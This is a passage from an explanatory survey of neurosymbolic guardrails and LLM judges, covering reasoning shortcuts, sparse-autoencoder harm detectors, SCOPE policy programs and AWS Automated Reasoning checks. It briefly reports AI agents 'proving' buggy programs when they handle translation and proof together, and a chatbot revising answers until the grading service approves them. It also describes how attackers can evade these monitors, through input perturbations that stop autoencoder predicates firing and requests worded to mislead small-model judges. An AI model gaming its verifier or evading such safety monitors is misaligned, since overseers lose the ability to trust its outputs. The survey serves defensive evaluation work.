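*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato et al., 2024) presents rsbench, a set of adjustable tasks known to allow shortcuts, with measures of how well a model grounds its predicates. It concludes from experiments that getting high-quality predicates is far from solved for both purely neural and neurosymbolic models. Adding rules to a network therefore doesn't by itself make its predicates trustworthy.

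One of the measures, concept collapse, is the share of possible combinations of predicates that a model never reports. The network that calls everything a red light reports two of the four combinations in the driving example, so its collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. But a network that swaps the two predicates, reporting every pedestrian as a red light and vice versa, reports all four combinations. Its collapse is zero, the same as a perfect network's, and only labels on the predicates would reveal the swap.

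Developers can also check for shortcuts before training. The countrss tool in rsbench uses a logical formula to estimate how many wrong readings of the predicates fit the rules and the data. An exact count quickly becomes impractical, and even the estimate assumes that the network reads each predicate separately. A procedure that Takemura and colleagues published in 2026 checks only whether any shortcut exists, which is a simpler problem. According to Marconato and colleagues, the procedure is sound, but its certificate covers only the rules and the combinations in the data. It therefore doesn't rule out other errors, such as misreading an image because of fog.

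### When the final rule is learned too

A concept bottleneck model is a network that first predicts a list of named concepts and then computes its verdict from those concepts alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues popularised the design in 2020 with models that identified birds from features such as wing colour and graded arthritis from features of knee X-rays. A doctor who disagreed that an X-ray showed a bone spur could correct that value and see how the grade changed.

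These models learn the final step from data, whereas the car's rule was written by hand. Developers normally train each concept on its own labels, which removes most of the ambiguity. Without such labels, a learned final step adds to the ambiguity. If the network swaps two concepts and the final step swaps their weights, every verdict stays the same, so the verdicts don't reveal the mistake even when the rule treats red lights and pedestrians differently. Concept scores can also carry hidden information. A model might use 0.81 for a probable mild bone spur and 0.89 for a probable severe one, and the final step could learn to tell them apart although both scores mean "bone spur" to the doctor.

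### Predicates from a sparse autoencoder

Instead of choosing predicates and training a network to detect them, developers can look for predicates that a language model has already learned. Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, do this with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from them. With activations *a* and features *h*, it computes

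```
h    = f(W·a + b)        f sets small values to zero
a'   = V·h + c           the rebuilt activations
loss = |a - a'|^2 + k·(|h1| + |h2| + ...)
```

The first part of the loss penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers hope each feature will then stand for one recognisable thing, whereas a single activation usually responds to many unrelated things.

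Aswal and Hudelot took 2,048 activations per token from the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, and turned them into 8,192 features. A feature becomes a predicate through a threshold. In the best configurations, the threshold was the feature's average value plus 2.5 to 3.5 standard deviations. For a feature with an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.04, a multiple of 2.5 gives a threshold of 0.12. An "or of ands" formula then combines the predicates:

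```
fires(r) = true if h_r > threshold_r
block    = (fires(3) and fires(17)) or (fires(5) and fires(8) and fires(40)) or ...
```

Each bracket is a clause, and the guardrail blocks the prompt if all the features in any one clause fire. Most of the tested rules are simpler and just count how many features fire. The most successful one blocks a prompt if at least 8 of 134 selected features fire on the same token. Written as an "or of ands", this rule would have about two trillion clauses, one for each choice of eight features.

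The test used 250 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public dataset, and 250 harmless ones written by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. GPT-4.1 also rewrote the direct questions as disguised, indirect ones.

| Guardrail | Harmful prompts blocked (of 250) | Harmless prompts blocked (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's own refusals | 54 | 4 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B version | 98 | 0 |
| Any feature fires | 232 | 228 |
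| At least 8 firings in the prompt | 207 | 103 |
| At least 10 firings in the prompt | 175 | 59 |
| At least 8 features fire on one token | 197 | 54 |

The best rule caught twice as many harmful prompts as Llama Guard, but it also blocked more than one in five harmless ones, which would make a chatbot close to unusable. Llama Guard blocked no harmless prompts, so a fair comparison would lower its threshold until it also blocked 54 of them, then count the harmful prompts it caught. The table also reports the best settings from a search, apparently over the same test prompts, which inflates the rules' scores. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources, so some features may have detected differences in style or subject. Pairs of similar prompts, like those in XSTest, would be a harder test.

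A revised version of the paper renames the system ConceptGuard and describes a linear classifier over the features instead of a logical formula.

### Where the feature names came from

Aswal and Hudelot discarded 7,719 features because they were almost always near zero. They had GPT-4.1 sort the remaining 473 into 339 "junk" features and 134 "rich" ones, based on the 100 tokens that activated each feature most strongly. One junk feature responded to the word "here" in a sentence that opened every prompt. To name what a rich feature detects, they collected the labels of the ten prompts that activated it most. Some labels came from the datasets and some from GPT-4.1, which had grouped the labels into broad categories such as "Hate Speech and Discrimination".

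The result is too vague to read as a set of predicates. Each rich feature belongs to several categories, about three on average, and 131 of the 134 belong to "Illegal and Dangerous Activities". The top tokens of one rich feature include "vulnerabilities", "prices", "leaf", "screenplay" and "animals". Aswal and Hudelot acknowledge that features with several meanings make it hard to write unambiguous rules.

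The names also had no part in the results, because none of the rules in the table uses a category. The team left rules for particular kinds of harm to later work. The experiment measured how often the guardrail blocked the right prompts, which doesn't establish whether a feature called "hate speech" fires on hate speech and nothing else. The autoencoder learned from 1,500 prompts, all from collections of harmful prompts, so a feature that fires on talk of crime may fire just as readily on a question about a detective novel. A reviewer can at least see which token set off eight features, and that may be more useful than the features' names.

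### Whether the features help detection

Rebuilding activations and detecting harm are different goals, and the first may get in the way of the second. Rahman (2026), in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, compared classifiers that used autoencoder features with linear probes on the raw activations. The figures are AUROC, where 0.5 is the score of a coin toss:

| Model | Raw activations | Autoencoder features |
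|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

The features did worse on all four models, and larger autoencoders and more complex classifiers did not close the gap. Rahman blames the way autoencoders learn. Suppose a prompt's topic moves the activations by up to 10 in one direction, and its harmfulness moves them by up to 0.1 in another. An autoencoder that drops the second direction loses the information a guardrail needs, but this adds only about a ten-thousandth as much squared error as dropping the first.

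By contrast, *NExT-Guard* (2026) reports that a guardrail that monitors autoencoder features outperformed classifiers trained with supervision. The two findings can both be true because the comparisons differ. *NExT-Guard* builds on the idea that a well-trained safety classifier already holds a risk signal for each token, and it compares its guardrail with other complete safeguards. Rahman compares autoencoder features with a probe on the same activations the features come from, which tests more directly what the autoencoder adds or loses.

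Rahman proposes using each method for what it does well. A probe on the raw activations decides whether to flag a prompt, and the autoencoder then supplies named features as an explanation. In 98% of harmful prompts, at least one of the ten strongest features had a name related to safety. That figure would be more informative alongside the same figure for harmless prompts. But because the features don't produce the verdict, correcting one wouldn't change it, so this arrangement gives up the main attraction of a neurosymbolic guardrail.

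An attacker can also interfere with the features. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* found that, in most of the scenarios tested, tiny changes to the input could alter the concepts the features appeared to represent while hardly changing the language model's own activations. An attacker could therefore keep a predicate from firing while the model still processes the request in much the same way.

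### Checking predicates one at a time

Defenders of systems like PL-Guard can reply that the car's problem does not arise in the same form there. PL-Guard prompts a language model with plain-English questions, such as whether a response refuses the request. The model learned what "refuse" means from ordinary text, not from verdicts passed back through PL-Guard's rules. The problem could return if a developer fine-tuned the model on final verdicts alone. The model's answers may still be wrong, but anyone can test them by asking people the same questions and comparing the answers.

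Checking the predicates against human labels takes a moderate amount of work. If people label 200 cases for one predicate and the model's answers match 190 of the labels, its accuracy is 95%, give or take 3 percentage points. At 200 cases each, PL-Guard's 16 predicates would need 3,200 labels. A new model or a reworded question would require retesting, though not necessarily new labels.

There is some evidence that developers do this, mostly for parts of the problem. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard, one of the classifiers behind R²-Guard, against labels from Meta's red team. Chen and colleagues also checked which individual rules ShieldAgent reported as violated. This is a finer test than checking verdicts, but a rule can still give the right result because of the wrong predicate, as in the car example. Chatterji and colleagues judged PL-Guard by its final answers, and the results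 from their two automatic evaluators differed widely even on how many safe prompts it had refused.

Comparing a model's output with human labels can show that it confuses two predicates only if the test includes cases where one predicate is true and the other is false. Suppose 95% of an airline's test conversations contain either both a legal threat and an injury or neither. A model that swaps the two predicates will agree with the human labels 95% of the time on each. Its errors are all in the remaining 5%, so the people who build the test have to look for conversations that contain only one of the two.

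## Policies compiled into programs that call small models

PL-Guard and ShieldAgent combine their predicates with short logical rules. Written policies often require more, such as counting events, comparing one part of a conversation with another and making exceptions that depend on what happened earlier. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) turns such a policy into an ordinary Python program, which calls small language models for the questions that need judgement and handles everything else in code.

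### The parts of a program

A SCOPE program consists of predicates, extractors and the code that connects them. Each predicate is a question with a fixed set of answers, usually "yes" and "no", and a small model answers it without writing out any reasoning. Extractors are exact functions that get information from the input, such as the agent's last reply or the number of words in a message. The connecting code determines which text goes with which question and turns the answers into a verdict.

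One of the policies that Mazza and Levi tested requires a customer-service agent to hand a conversation to a human once the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, in any wording. A message doesn't count if it adds information that changes the situation. A program for this policy could look like this:

```
REPEAT = "Does the last message repeat the first one's open request?"

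def must_escalate(chat):
    n = number_of_customer_messages(chat)    # extractor
    for i in range(n):
        count = 1
        for j in range(i + 1, n):
            part = excerpt(chat, i, j)       # extractor
            if ask(REPEAT, part) == "yes":   # small model
                count = count + 1
        if count >= 3:
            return True
    return False
```

For each customer message, the program counts that message and any later ones that repeat its request. Suppose a passenger writes "Where is my refund?", "I'm still waiting for my money", "When does the desk open?" and "That didn't help, I want my refund". When the small model compares each of the last three messages with the first, it should answer "yes", "no" and "yes", so the count reaches three. The model only has to recognise repeated requests, because the code counts them.

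The programs SCOPE produces don't always divide the work so cleanly between the code and the small model. Mazza and Levi show an intermediate program for this task that judges whether the agent handled the conversation correctly. Its first question covers the whole conversation, and the small model has to do the counting itself. The second asks whether the agent's last reply connects the customer with a human. The code returns "correct" if the two answers match.

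### Why checklists and weighted rules fall short

Earlier methods also split a judgement into small questions but combine the answers more simply. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives a language model a checklist of yes/no questions about a text and scores the text by the share of "yes" answers. People write the first questions, and a model adds variations and filters them.

In *RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes rules after reading labelled examples. For each text, the model marks every rule as pointing to "yes" (+1), pointing to "no" (−1) or not applicable (0). Logistic regression, which uses the same formula as a linear probe, then learns a weight for each rule. The language model receives the examples with the largest errors and proposes better rules.

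Sums of this kind can misapply the escalation policy. Suppose the model answers, for each message, whether it repeats an earlier one. A customer who asks about a refund three times gets two "yes" answers. So does a customer who asks twice about a refund and twice about a seat, although only the first customer should reach a human. A single question about the whole conversation would avoid the problem, but the model would again have to do the counting.

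Judging whether the agent acted correctly is even harder with a weighted sum. The agent is right if a handover was due and happened, or if it was not due and did not happen. If a "yes" to either question (was a handover due, and did it happen) raises the score, the first case scores highest and the second lowest. Both kinds of mistake fall in between, so no threshold can separate correct actions from mistakes. The 286 test conversations divide almost evenly among the four combinations, so even with perfect answers to both questions, the best possible weights would get only 76% of them right.

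Yang and colleagues provide good evidence for leaving the final calculation to code. With DeepSeek-V3.2, their formula detected AI-generated texts with 90.7% accuracy. When the same model received the rules in a prompt and made the decision itself, accuracy was 89.6%, and adding the learned weights to the prompt lowered it to 85.2%. The formula was the most consistent method across six tasks and three models, though it did not score highest in every test.

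### How the search finds a program

SCOPE's search starts with 39 to 103 human-labelled examples and a single question that contains the whole policy. The small model answers this question for every example. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, then revise the program in rounds.

In each round, one agent looks for the causes of the wrong verdicts. It replays the code with the recorded answers, identifies which answers would have to change to correct the verdicts, and reads the text the small model was given. The cause may be a badly worded question or a mistake in the code, such as passing the wrong part of a conversation. A second agent rewrites the program. It must justify each change by a clause in the policy, because a change that only fits a phrase in one example would probably fail on new cases. If several rounds bring no improvement, the search returns to the best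 program so far and tries something substantially different.

Other agents then look for cases where the new program departs from the policy, and some of them examine the program as a whole. In one task, an automated critic reviews short fitness messages, and the program must judge whether the critic was right. An agent wrote a two-sentence message, which broke the one-sentence limit, and a review that rejected it for "three separate statements joined by semicolons". The message had no semicolons, so the critic's reason was wrong. The program still accepted the review because its code checked only that the message had more than one sentence.

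Other generated cases test one question at a time. In one, a customer asks for a refund because a blender never arrived. The customer then reports that the tracking page shows a signed delivery, asks again, and later asks a third time. The program counted three requests. According to the label, the second message didn't count because it changed the situation from a lost parcel to a disputed delivery.

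The agent that writes a case also proposes a label. Opus, acting as the teacher, then labels the case from the full policy without seeing that proposal, and the case joins the examples only if the two labels agree. The search stops after eight rounds, or earlier if the program gets 98% of the current examples right. It returns the program that did best on the original, human-labelled examples.

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) searches for programs in a similar way. A language model edits an earlier program. The software then runs the new version on validation examples, stores the result in a tree, and picks the next program to edit from that tree. It picks better programs more often, but sometimes picks weaker ones so that the search doesn't get stuck. AFlow aims for a high score on a fixed set of examples and doesn't generate new cases from a policy.

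### Results with small models

Mazza and Levi used four tasks. Escalation is the handover policy, and Coaching is the review of the fitness critic. Plan requires finding a research agent's plan in a record of tens of thousands of characters and checking, among other things, that it mentions only tools the agent has. Tile-match requires identifying which tiles on a financial dashboard a user means, if any. Its score is the number of tiles that are both chosen and correct, divided by the number that are chosen, correct or both.

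Three small models answered the questions: gpt-5.4-nano, gpt-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in order of increasing strength. Each result is the average of nine measurements, three test runs for each of three separate searches. The table shows the results for gpt-5.4-nano, the weakest model. "Best rewritten prompt" is the better result from two programs that automatically improve a prompt without splitting up the task.

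| Method, with gpt-5.4-nano | Coaching | Escalation | Plan | Tile-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Best rewritten prompt | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| CheckEval | – | 0.58 | 0.54 | – |
| RLIE | – | 0.58 | 0.73 | – |
| AFlow | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| SCOPE | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Across the three models, SCOPE had the best score or tied for it in 10 of 12 settings. AFlow won the other two, both on Escalation. AFlow had an advantage because its prompts could ask the small model to reason in steps, while every other method allowed only a label. Some of the differences are tiny. SCOPE's lead over AFlow on Coaching is only one or two of the 71 test messages, and averaging nine measurements doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from such a small test set.

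SCOPE helps most when the model is weak. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it tied with a simpler method on three of the four tasks, and on Coaching its search ended with a single question, which amounts to a better prompt. Moving from the weakest model to the strongest raised average accuracy by 0.26 with rewritten prompts but by only 0.09 with SCOPE.

The checklist scored only 0.70 on Escalation, even with Gemini 3.5 Flash. RLIE's score rose from 0.58 with the weakest model to 0.92 with Gemini, probably because a strong model can apply a rule that states the whole comparison in words. In that case the model does the logic, and RLIE's weights contribute little.

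Mazza and Levi tested how much the generated cases contribute by running the search without them, five times per task with gpt-5.4-nano. Accuracy fell from 0.839 to 0.783 on Coaching, from 0.865 to 0.813 on Plan and from 0.782 to 0.744 on Tile-match, and stayed the same on Escalation. The cases account for only about an eighth of SCOPE's average gain over putting the policy in the prompt. The prompt-rewriting methods in the main comparison lacked these extra training cases, but SCOPE beat the rewritten prompts on all four tasks even without the cases.

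### Comparison with large reasoning models

An operator could instead give the whole policy to a large model that reasons before it answers. Mazza and Levi tested two such models. They also ran the programs they had found with gpt-5.4-nano, unchanged, on five open models with reasoning switched off. The table includes the two best and the weakest of the five.

| System | Coaching | Escalation | Plan | Tile-match | Average |
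|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5, whole policy | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.885 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole policy | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.865 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, SCOPE program | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.860 |
| Qwen3-235B, SCOPE program | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.850 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, SCOPE program | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.718 |

The large models scored slightly higher on average, though DeepSeek did best on two tasks. Nemotron's results show that an operator can't assume a program will work equally well on every cheap model. Splitting up the task can also lower scores. For example, Qwen3-235B scored 0.90 on Plan with the whole policy in its prompt and 0.86 with the program.

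The case for SCOPE is stronger on cost. Mazza and Levi estimate that using Gemini 3.1 Pro costs 9 to 47 times as much as running a program, depending on the task. They assume a price of $0.15 per million input tokens and ignore the cost of the small model's one-word answers. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the search, in which Opus runs for up to eight rounds. That cost would be negligible for a company with millions of conversations a month, but a company that handles a few hundred, or rewrites its policy every week, might spend more on the search than it saves.

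### Whether a judge gives the same verdict twice

A guardrail should also give the same verdict each time it runs on the same case. Mazza and Levi ran four systems five times each on Tile-match. The verdict changed at least once in 5% to 7% of cases for the SCOPE programs on DeepSeek and Qwen3-235B, compared with 37% for gpt-5.5 and 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The programs may not fully explain the large gap. The small models answered without reasoning, while the large ones wrote out a chain of thought, which can vary between runs. A fairer test would also have measured DeepSeek with the whole policy in its prompt and no reasoning. Tile-match is also an unusually demanding task for this comparison, because adding or dropping a single tile counts as a change.

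Other research confirms that LLM judges are inconsistent but finds very different rates. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges compare pairs of answers ten times each. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was set to zero, and many developers expect this to make the output repeatable. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from its usual verdict in only 0.13% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 5% to 10%. Haiku made each judgement as a single task, so a judge can be very stable without splitting the task up.

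These percentages are lower than Mazza and Levi's partly because they measure something else. If a judge returns "yes" four times and "no" once, Mazza and Levi count one changed case, whereas a flip rate counts one deviating verdict in five. In Ayyagari's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9% overall and about 40% among the comparisons on which its verdict ever changed. By Mazza and Levi's measure, its verdict must therefore have changed on roughly 12% of all comparisons. That is still well below the 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on Tile-match, even though Ayyagari ran twice as many repetitions.

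Ayyagari, who works at Google and ran all four judges on Google's cloud, didn't establish the cause. One possible cause is rounding, since a server processes many users' requests together and the order in which it adds numbers can vary with the load. The small models in a SCOPE program run on the same kind of server, so they could be affected too.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a higher average flip rate of 13.6% for two older OpenAI models over 50 repetitions. The test was deliberately hard. It used 29 pairs of similarly good answers, ran at the default temperature and varied the order of the answers, so some of the flips may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but didn't remove it. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports flip rates of 2% to 9% for leading models when the same input is repeated unchanged.

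Such noise matters less for ranking AI models than for deciding a single case. Ayyagari found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors largely averaged out over hundreds of prompts, and the top-ranked models kept their places in all ten runs. But a passenger who asks for a refund gets only one verdict, so errors cannot average out. An operator could take a majority vote over several runs of the judge, but Yagubyan needed 11 runs for the vote to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time.

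Independent evidence supports the idea that narrow questions make judgements more consistent. Lee and colleagues measured how well 12 models agreed with each other about the quality of summaries, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.09 when the models gave overall scores and 0.48 when they answered CheckEval's checklist. Because this is agreement between different models, it is only weak evidence about one model's consistency from run to run.

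### A program without a proof

The code in a SCOPE program is exact, and a person can sometimes check it completely. The intermediate escalation program, for example, has two yes/no answers, so there are only four combinations to check. But this check covers only the step from answers to verdict. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that SCOPE relies on a strong model's reading of the policy instead of a formal verifier, unlike systems that translate policies into formulas for a solver.

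That reading can be disputed. In the blender case, the customer asked for the same refund three times, and many people would say it was time for a human to take over. The label depends on whether a signed delivery "changes the situation", and two readings by language models decided that question. If both readings share a mistake, the search will revise a correct program until it makes the same mistake.

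The search also learns only from final verdicts, which is what led to the self-driving car's reasoning shortcut. In the intermediate escalation program, for example, the verdict is still right if the small model misjudges both whether a handover was due and whether it happened. Requiring every change to be based on a policy clause makes a systematic shortcut less likely. However, Mazza and Levi report accuracy only for the final verdicts, so the accuracy of the individual answers is unknown.

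A trace may also explain less than intended. When the small model does the counting as part of a single question, the trace shows that it answered "yes" but not which three messages it counted. The loop in the first program would record every comparison, so an engineer could quickly find the wrong one.

Mazza and Levi work for Plurai, a company in this market, and they built or modified all four test sets, which they have published. None of the tasks involves dangerous content, and the results don't separate missed violations from false alarms. Nobody in the tests tried to deceive the guardrail either. Someone seeking help with a weapon would word the request to get a wrong answer from a small model, and one wrong answer can change the program's verdict.

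## Policies translated into formulas for a solver

A SCOPE program applies a policy but doesn't prove anything about it. If developers express the policy as logical formulas, a solver can prove that an answer follows from them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has offered such a guardrail, called Automated Reasoning checks, since August 2025. It checks what chatbots tell people about written rules, such as an airline's refund terms or an employer's conditions for parental leave. Language models translate both the rules and each of the chatbot's answers into formulas. The solver's proof is exact, but it applies only to the translations, which can be wrong.

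### From a document to formulas

Autoformalization is the translation of ordinary text into logic. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, for the 2026 verification conference CAV) describes how Amazon does it. Software splits the document into passages, and a language model picks out the statements in each passage that logic can express. The model then declares variables for these statements and writes rules that connect the variables. If a formula is malformed, the software returns the error to the model for repair. Finally, the software merges variables that seem to mean the same thing in different passages.

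Each variable has a type (true or false, a number, or one of a fixed list of values) and a description in English. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, part of the product's documentation, gives this rule for parental leave, in a notation that puts each operator before the things it connects:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

The formula means that a full-time employee with more than 12 months of service is eligible. According to AWS, the variable descriptions affect the accuracy of later translations more than anything else. If the description of `tenureMonths` doesn't include an instruction to convert years into months, an employee who writes "I've been here for 2 years" may get no useful result.

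A person can then optionally review the rules. AWS provides a report that links every rule to the sentences it came from, and reviewers can read the rules in template English ("if ... then ..."). They can also write test questions, or have the solver generate scenarios and then judge whether the policy allows them. In An and colleagues' test, a 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, which would take about 24 hours to review at one minute per rule.

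When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises (the facts of the case) and a conclusion (what the chatbot claims). The solver checks whether the translations agree in meaning. By default, all three must agree before the guardrail gives a definite verdict.

### A refund policy with three rules

Suppose an airline refunds passengers whose flight it cancels and passengers who ask within 24 hours of booking, but gives no refund once a passenger has flown any part of the trip. The policy becomes three rules:

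```
1   if airline_cancelled           then refund_due
2   if hours_since_booking < 24    then refund_due
3   if flown                       then not refund_due
```

To check an answer, the solver first assumes that it is false. If this contradicts the rules and premises, the answer must be true, and the result is "valid". The solver also assumes that the answer is true, and if that leads to a contradiction, the result is "invalid". If neither assumption leads to a contradiction, the answer could be true or false under the rules and premises, and Amazon calls the result "satisfiable".

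| Question | Chatbot's answer | Premise | Could the answer be false? | Could it be true? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You cancelled my flight. Do I get a refund?" | "Yes." | `airline_cancelled` | no (rule 1) | yes | valid |
| "I flew out on Monday. Can I get a refund?" | "Yes." | `flown` | yes | no (rule 3) | invalid |
| "I booked three days ago and changed my mind. Can I get a refund?" | "No." | `hours_since_booking = 72` | yes | yes | undetermined |

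The third result follows from the policy's three rules, because none of them excludes other reasons for a refund. It may look like a mistake because most readers would take the policy as a complete list of reasons. If the airline added a rule that no refund is due unless rule 1 or 2 applies, and the translation also recorded that the airline had not cancelled the flight, the solver would confirm the "No".

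A solver is good at finding combinations of rules that people and language models overlook. In an example from An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park, and a chatbot says this isn't enough. The normal senior price is $35.75. The solver found that the senior could get in for $35.34 by accepting a smaller discount in return for paying partly with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value. Two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, had approved the chatbot's answer.

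Even this result depends on how the policy is translated. The policy applies a 10% tax to "the final expense", and $35.34 is correct only if that means the money the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the full admission fee, paying with credits would cost $35.94, and the chatbot would have been right.

### Finding rules that conflict

Rules 1 and 3 conflict if a passenger has flown out and the airline then cancels the return flight. To find the conflict, the reviewer has to ask the solver about a case where `airline_cancelled` and `flown` are both true. Neither value of `refund_due` then satisfies the rules, and the solver reports rules 1 and 3 as the cause, a result Amazon calls "impossible". Software can run the same check before deployment on every pair of rules with opposite conclusions. Asking only whether all three rules can be true together would miss the conflict, because they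 can be, for instance for a passenger who hasn't flown yet.

An undetected conflict between rules can lead the solver to certify contradictory answers without producing an error message. The solver treats all the rules as true, so it excludes the possibility that a passenger has both a flown leg and a cancelled one. For a passenger who does have both, it certifies "Yes, you get a refund" if they mention only the cancelled return flight, and "No, you don't" if they mention only the flown outbound flight.

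An and colleagues found a conflict like this in Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first states that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions much later. The language model turned the first statement into a rule without exceptions. When the team tested a question from a passenger who had been denied boarding, the result was "impossible", and the solver returned the two rules responsible.

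A solver can't decide which conflicting rule should prevail, and some gaps in a policy don't show up as conflicts. Ryanair's policy allows refunds for passengers whose departure is delayed by at least five hours, but it's unclear whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight, so someone at the airline has to decide.

### A valid proof of the wrong claim

Suppose the model that translates the airline's policy reverses the comparison in the second rule:

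```
policy:   if hours_since_booking < 24   then refund_due
formula:  if hours_since_booking > 24   then refund_due
```

A passenger who booked three days ago asks for a refund, and the chatbot says yes. The solver derives that a refund is due because 72 hours is more than 24, and returns "valid". An outsider could check every step of this proof and find no error, but the proof relies on a formula that doesn't match the airline's policy.

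The translation of the conversation can also go wrong. If a passenger writes "You moved my flight to 6 a.m., so I cancelled", a model might set `airline_cancelled` to true. The solver would then prove that a refund is due, although the airline only moved the flight and the passenger cancelled. The documentation also warns about facts that the policy has no variable for. A student's claim "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might be judged valid if no variable records whether the note is fake. AWS expects the service to list the fake note as untranslated, and advises operators to treat untranslated text as a warning.

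*What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, an overview by AWS, says that the service handles only English and doesn't protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text. The service only reports its findings, so the operator's own software has to block or rewrite the answer.

Translation can badly undermine a sound proof, as an experiment with computer programs shows. In *Neuro-Formal Verification*, Lahiri (2026) had AI agents check 103 correct Python programs and 103 buggy ones by translating them into a language with a mature proof checker. An agent free to handle the translation and the proof together "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. When Lahiri split the work into stages and hid the goal during translation, the system gave verdicts on only 128 of the 206 programs, but 92% of those verdicts were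 right.

### How often Amazon's checks are right

An and colleagues tested the service on ConditionalQA, a public set of questions whose answers often hold only under certain conditions. Nobody had reviewed the translated policies used in the test. The test set had 377 correct answers and 186 others. The team made most of the others by altering correct answers, for example by deleting a necessary condition or changing a "yes" to a "no", and some came from questions that the documents don't answer. Because language models can vary from run to run, the team checked each example three times, which gave 1,131 decisions on correct answers and 558 on the others.

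For comparison, they gave the documents and answers to LLM judges and ran LINC, an earlier system that combines a language model with a logic prover.

| Method | Correct answers confirmed (of 1,131) | Other answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% |
| Amazon, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 6.8% | 99.2% |
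| Amazon, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 98.4% |
| Three LLM judges, unanimous | 366 | 30 | 7.6% | 98.2% |
| One LLM judge with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 7.3% | 97.1% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 1.3% | 99.9% |

With the default setting, the service left 962 of the 1,131 correct answers (85%) unconfirmed. Requiring three matching translations instead of one prevented 17 wrong approvals, but also 148 correct ones. Requiring agreement can't catch an error in the policy's rules, because all three translations use the same rules. It also takes time, with checks averaging 5 to 15 seconds. LINC made fewer wrong approvals, but it failed to produce a usable translation in 696 of the 1,689 decisions.

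An and colleagues argue that an unconfirmed answer isn't a failure, because the chatbot can revise it or pass the question to an employee. That is reasonable for a bank whose chatbot might promise someone a loan at 0% interest. But if employees had to handle 85% of the correct answers, the chatbot would save little work.

Human review improved the results in the Ryanair case. After several hours of work on the rules, the service confirmed 20 of 44 correct answers instead of 11, and its wrong approvals fell from two to none. But the test included only 18 incorrect answers, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 15%. The team had also used about two thirds of the test questions while revising the rules.

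The service's explanations can help a chatbot correct itself. In a test on reviewed policies from six businesses, a language model used this feedback to revise its answers, and the share that the service marked valid rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. But the model had rewritten these answers to satisfy the same service that graded them. In a similar experiment on ConditionalQA, the service approved 123 answers after up to ten rounds. A panel of three LLM judges rejected about 53 of them, but it also rejects many correct answers. The service did better on 14 questions that the documents can't answer, approving a revised answer to only one. The panel, used in the same way, approved answers to nine.

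### What Amazon means by "soundness"

Soundness in the logical sense allows no exceptions. An and colleagues use the word for a measured rate, one minus the share of wrong approvals among all decisions. For the default setting, this is

```
1 - 10 / 1,689 = 99.4%
```

The rate includes every decision in which the service approved nothing, so a guardrail that never approved an answer would score 100%. It also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If a chatbot gives one wrong answer in a hundred, a guardrail that approves everything scores 99%. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, so they also report the share of correct answers that the service confirmed.

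They chose this measure because operators want to know how likely a request is to end in a wrong approval. A customer who sees an answer marked "valid" needs to know instead how likely that answer is to be wrong, which was 10 in 179, or about one in 18. The unanimous LLM judges were wrong in about one approval in 13. With so few errors, the difference could be due to chance. The service's higher soundness therefore comes mostly from approving fewer answers.

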